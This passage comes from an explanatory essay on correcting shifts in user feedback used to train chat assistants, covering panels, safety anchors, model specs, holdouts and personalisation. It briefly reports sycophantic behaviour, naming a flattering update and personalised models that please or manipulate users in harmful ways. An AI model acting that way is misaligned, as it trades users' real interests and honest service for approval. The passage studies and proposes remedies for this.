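Panels avoid reporting shift because participation doesn't depend on who tends to click feedback buttons. If the same people answer the same questions a year later, a company can also measure how preferences have changed without confusing that with a change in who is answering. But it needs to recruit new members as its users change, or the panel will come to represent an earlier population. Panels are also small. If a thousand people each rank responses to 20 prompts, they produce 20,000 rankings, which is enough to check a default tone but not to replace the reactions of millions of users.

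### Holding some things fixed

Anchors are parts of training or testing that don't change when the latest feedback does. One kind is a separate reward for something other than popularity. Meta, for example, trained its chatbot on rewards for helpfulness and safety as well as hearts. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together, while hearts and safety tended to conflict. Filtering unsafe examples out of the heart data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

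Adding rewards together still lets a reply's popularity make up for its being unhelpful. Suppose one reply scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, and another scores 1.0 and 2.0. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second wins by 1.30 to 1.11. If the company instead maximised hearts only among replies that score at least 1.4 for helpfulness, the first would win. Han and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint to stop the chatbot's needless goodbyes, but they didn't test it.

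The KL penalty also limits drift, but how much depends on which model is the reference. If each round uses the previous version, the changes multiply, as explained earlier. If every round uses the original model, and that model gave two replies equally often, steady 60–40 feedback at β = 1 raises the favoured reply to 60% and keeps it there in later rounds.

Methods for continual alignment build this idea into the training objective. Chen and colleagues summarise several of them in a formula that can be written as

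loss = loss on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier policies − κ × use of remembered preferences

where λ and κ set the strength of the last two terms. The middle one is a retention term, which resists changes to behaviour that earlier training established. The last is optional, and it rewards the model for drawing on a store of past preferences. Chen and colleagues point out that most existing methods deal with forgetting, in which a model loses a behaviour it had learned. Few deal with conflict, in which two groups want incompatible things at the same time. A retention term can stop an assistant forgetting how to write a terse reply, but it won't decide who should get one. They suggest keeping safety rules in a fixed part of the model and learning preferences in a small part that is easier to change.

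A company can also write down how its assistant should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as an evolving document that sets out intended behaviour for training and evaluation. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts for testing how well models follow it. OpenAI planned to add cases from real use. A company can block an update that fails such tests even if users rate it highly, as OpenAI promised to do for personality problems after its flattering update. A company worried about neglecting programmers could add their typical requests to the test and refuse to release any version that answers them with small talk.

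One objection to anchors is that they only replace one kind of entrenchment with another. A written specification reflects what the company's staff think is good, and a fixed reference model may reflect the tastes of its earliest users. Suppose programmers' feedback has trained a model to give the blunt reply 90% of the time. Its users then change, and 80% of verdicts favour the warm reply. If the company keeps the old model as its reference and uses β = 1, the best policy gives the warm reply only 31% of the time, however many updates follow.

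This objection is right about matters of taste, since the first users' favourite tone shouldn't bind everybody who comes later. It is less convincing about accuracy, safety or formatting that works with a screen reader, which shouldn't depend on how many people click on them. A company can hold those fixed and let tone change, replacing the reference model when a panel confirms that users as a whole want something different. Outsiders can also read a published specification and object to it, which they can't do with a reward model, though OpenAI still decides which objections to accept.

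### Updating slowly and watching who leaves

Slower updates limit the influence of a brief surge. In the earlier example of a week-long campaign by companionship users, a company that trained only on that week's data would give them an effective weight of 82%. Training on a full quarter's data would reduce that to 31%, which is still about three times their normal 10%, so slower updates work better when combined with reweighting.

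Waiting also delays improvements, and it means training on reactions to an older version. Cursor found that this can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A sensible compromise might be to fix broken features quickly but change the default personality rarely.

A long-run holdout mainly helps by giving the company time to see who leaves. The company assigns a small random share of accounts to an older version of the assistant, or to one trained without live feedback, and keeps them there through many updates. It must also assign new sign-ups at random. It then compares retention in the two groups, counting everyone it assigned, including those who have left.

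Testing each update separately could easily miss a slow decline. Suppose 80% of programmers stay each month, and each monthly update lowers that share by 0.3 percentage points. A test with the usual standards of certainty would need about 280,000 programmers in each arm to detect one such drop. After 12 updates the total drop is 3.6 points, and a comparison with a holdout group kept on the old version would need only about 2,000 in each arm. But people in the holdout miss real improvements for a year, and the company has to maintain the old version and fix any safety problems in it.

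These comparisons are useful only if the company reports results by group. An overall average can improve while a minority leaves, as it did in the model with −1 and +1. Meta's live test shows that reporting by group is practical. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort prompts by type of use and reported the change in hearts for each type. They would have learned more from retention or from a survey of people who never leave hearts.

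*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes automatic checks that could help identify the cause of a change. One measures whether the mix of topics has shifted since the last batch of conversations, another tests whether satisfaction has changed within a topic, and a third detects conversations that fit no existing topic. A shift in the mix suggests new users or new uses. A change within a topic could mean that people want something different, that different people are responding, or that the assistant has become worse. The researchers haven't yet tested these checks on live traffic.

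A holdout measures induced change but doesn't correct it.

### Giving different people different replies

Personalisation reduces the need for many people to share one default, which the remedies so far assume they must. Jin and colleagues examined the conversations of 5,000 ChatGPT users and found that 50% preferred full, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Any single default length would disappoint a large group. On tone, 85% preferred a serious style and 5% a casual one, so the casual group would almost never win a vote.

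When the trained model also received its description of a user, its replies suited that person better than ChatGPT's in 62% of comparisons, up from 55% without it. Its score for following instructions fell by one point, so attending to what a user usually wants may make a model slightly worse at doing what she has just asked for.

A company can also adjust a model's weights for each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model trained on one simulated user's messages matched, and sometimes beat, the same model given a full description of that user's preferences in its prompt. But maintaining separate weights for millions of people would cost much more than storing a description of each.

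Personalisation works best for people who have a long history with the assistant. Jin and colleagues tested their method on users with at least ten conversations and plenty of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model needed about 50 interactions to suit its user reliably, which would take ten months for somebody who sends five messages a month. Until then, that person gets the shared default, and gains very little if active users still determine it. A company that personalises its assistant therefore still needs to reweight the feedback that shapes the default.

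Personalization can confine people to their past preferences. Suppose a programmer asks for terse answers for a year and then starts learning a new programming language. She might now benefit from explanations, but the assistant has learned not to offer them, so she has no chance to react to one. The assistant could occasionally offer a longer answer, give less weight to old conversations, or let her read and edit its description of her.

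A more serious risk is that personalisation makes it easier to please people in ways that harm them, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment with gullible users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a personal model towards unsafe behaviour. Safety and honesty rules therefore have to apply to every personal version, and tests have to include conversations with many kinds of user.

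### Matching the remedies to the causes

A company that doesn't yet know why its feedback has changed should probably start with a panel and a holdout, because they help identify the cause. It can then choose among the other remedies.

| Remedy | Population shift | Preference change | Reporting shift | Induced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Counts newcomers by their number, not their activity | Little effect | Corrects it, if every group still reacts | Helps if weights follow sign-ups |
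| Distributionally robust optimisation | Protects a group that is becoming a minority | Protects people whose wishes haven't changed | Helps only if the quiet group still reacts sometimes | Can improve service before people leave |
| Panels and random requests | Track it, if recruitment keeps up | Measure it, if the same people answer again | Avoid it, apart from non-response | Can reach people who have left |
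| Anchors | Preserve basic quality, but may favour earlier users | May delay a change that users want | Limit the damage | Limit harmful influence on users |
| Slower updates and holdouts | Reduce the effect of brief surges | Delay the response | Reduce the effect of brief surges | Measure it |
| Personalisation | Lets old and new users get different replies | Follows each person, if it keeps learning | Reduces the effect on quiet users who have a history | Gives people less reason to leave, but can make manipulation easier |
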